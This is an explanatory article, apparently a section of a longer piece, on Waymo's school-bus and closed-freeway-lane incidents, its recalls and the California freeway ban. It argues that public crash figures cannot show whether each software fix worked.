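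Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were in session for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If citations had averaged one every four weeks, the chance of receiving none would be under 1% (e^(−5)). The citation rate has therefore probably fallen well below the 12 issued in seven weeks of autumn 2025. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it, and the first event in Waymo's own recall report did not lead to one. The improvement could also have come from changes made after the November update, or from driving less near schools.

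The public figures also can't show whether Waymo's cars do better than people at stopped buses. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 by Waymos since the start of the school year. If about 3,500 of the yearly total fall in that half of the year, Waymo accounted for 0.7% of them. That would mean its cars broke the law about seven times as often as other drivers if one in every 1,000 cars that met a stopped bus was a Waymo, but about a third as often if it was one in 50.

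Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Outsiders can't calculate a violation rate from that without a more exact number and a definition of an encounter. NHTSA's letter had asked for the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped bus and the results of every relevant test. With those answers, investigators could compare violation rates before and after each change and check whether the test cases included the situations that later went wrong.

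### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway fixes were also followed by a recurrence. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area faced the same danger in a form that looked different, and drove between cones into lanes under construction.

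NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that either failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, where a rule against blocking other vehicles overrode the duty to wait. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

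On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents happened despite the corrective actions taken after May. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy.

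The fix after May was therefore also incomplete. But the cars had been back on freeways for more than four months by then, and the number of closures they handled correctly in that time is not public.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents partly with its overall safety record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. After the Austin violations, Waymo cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

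These figures are important for deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but they are a poor measure of whether a particular fix worked. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash to the safety record, so the crash rate could keep falling even if the fix had done nothing.
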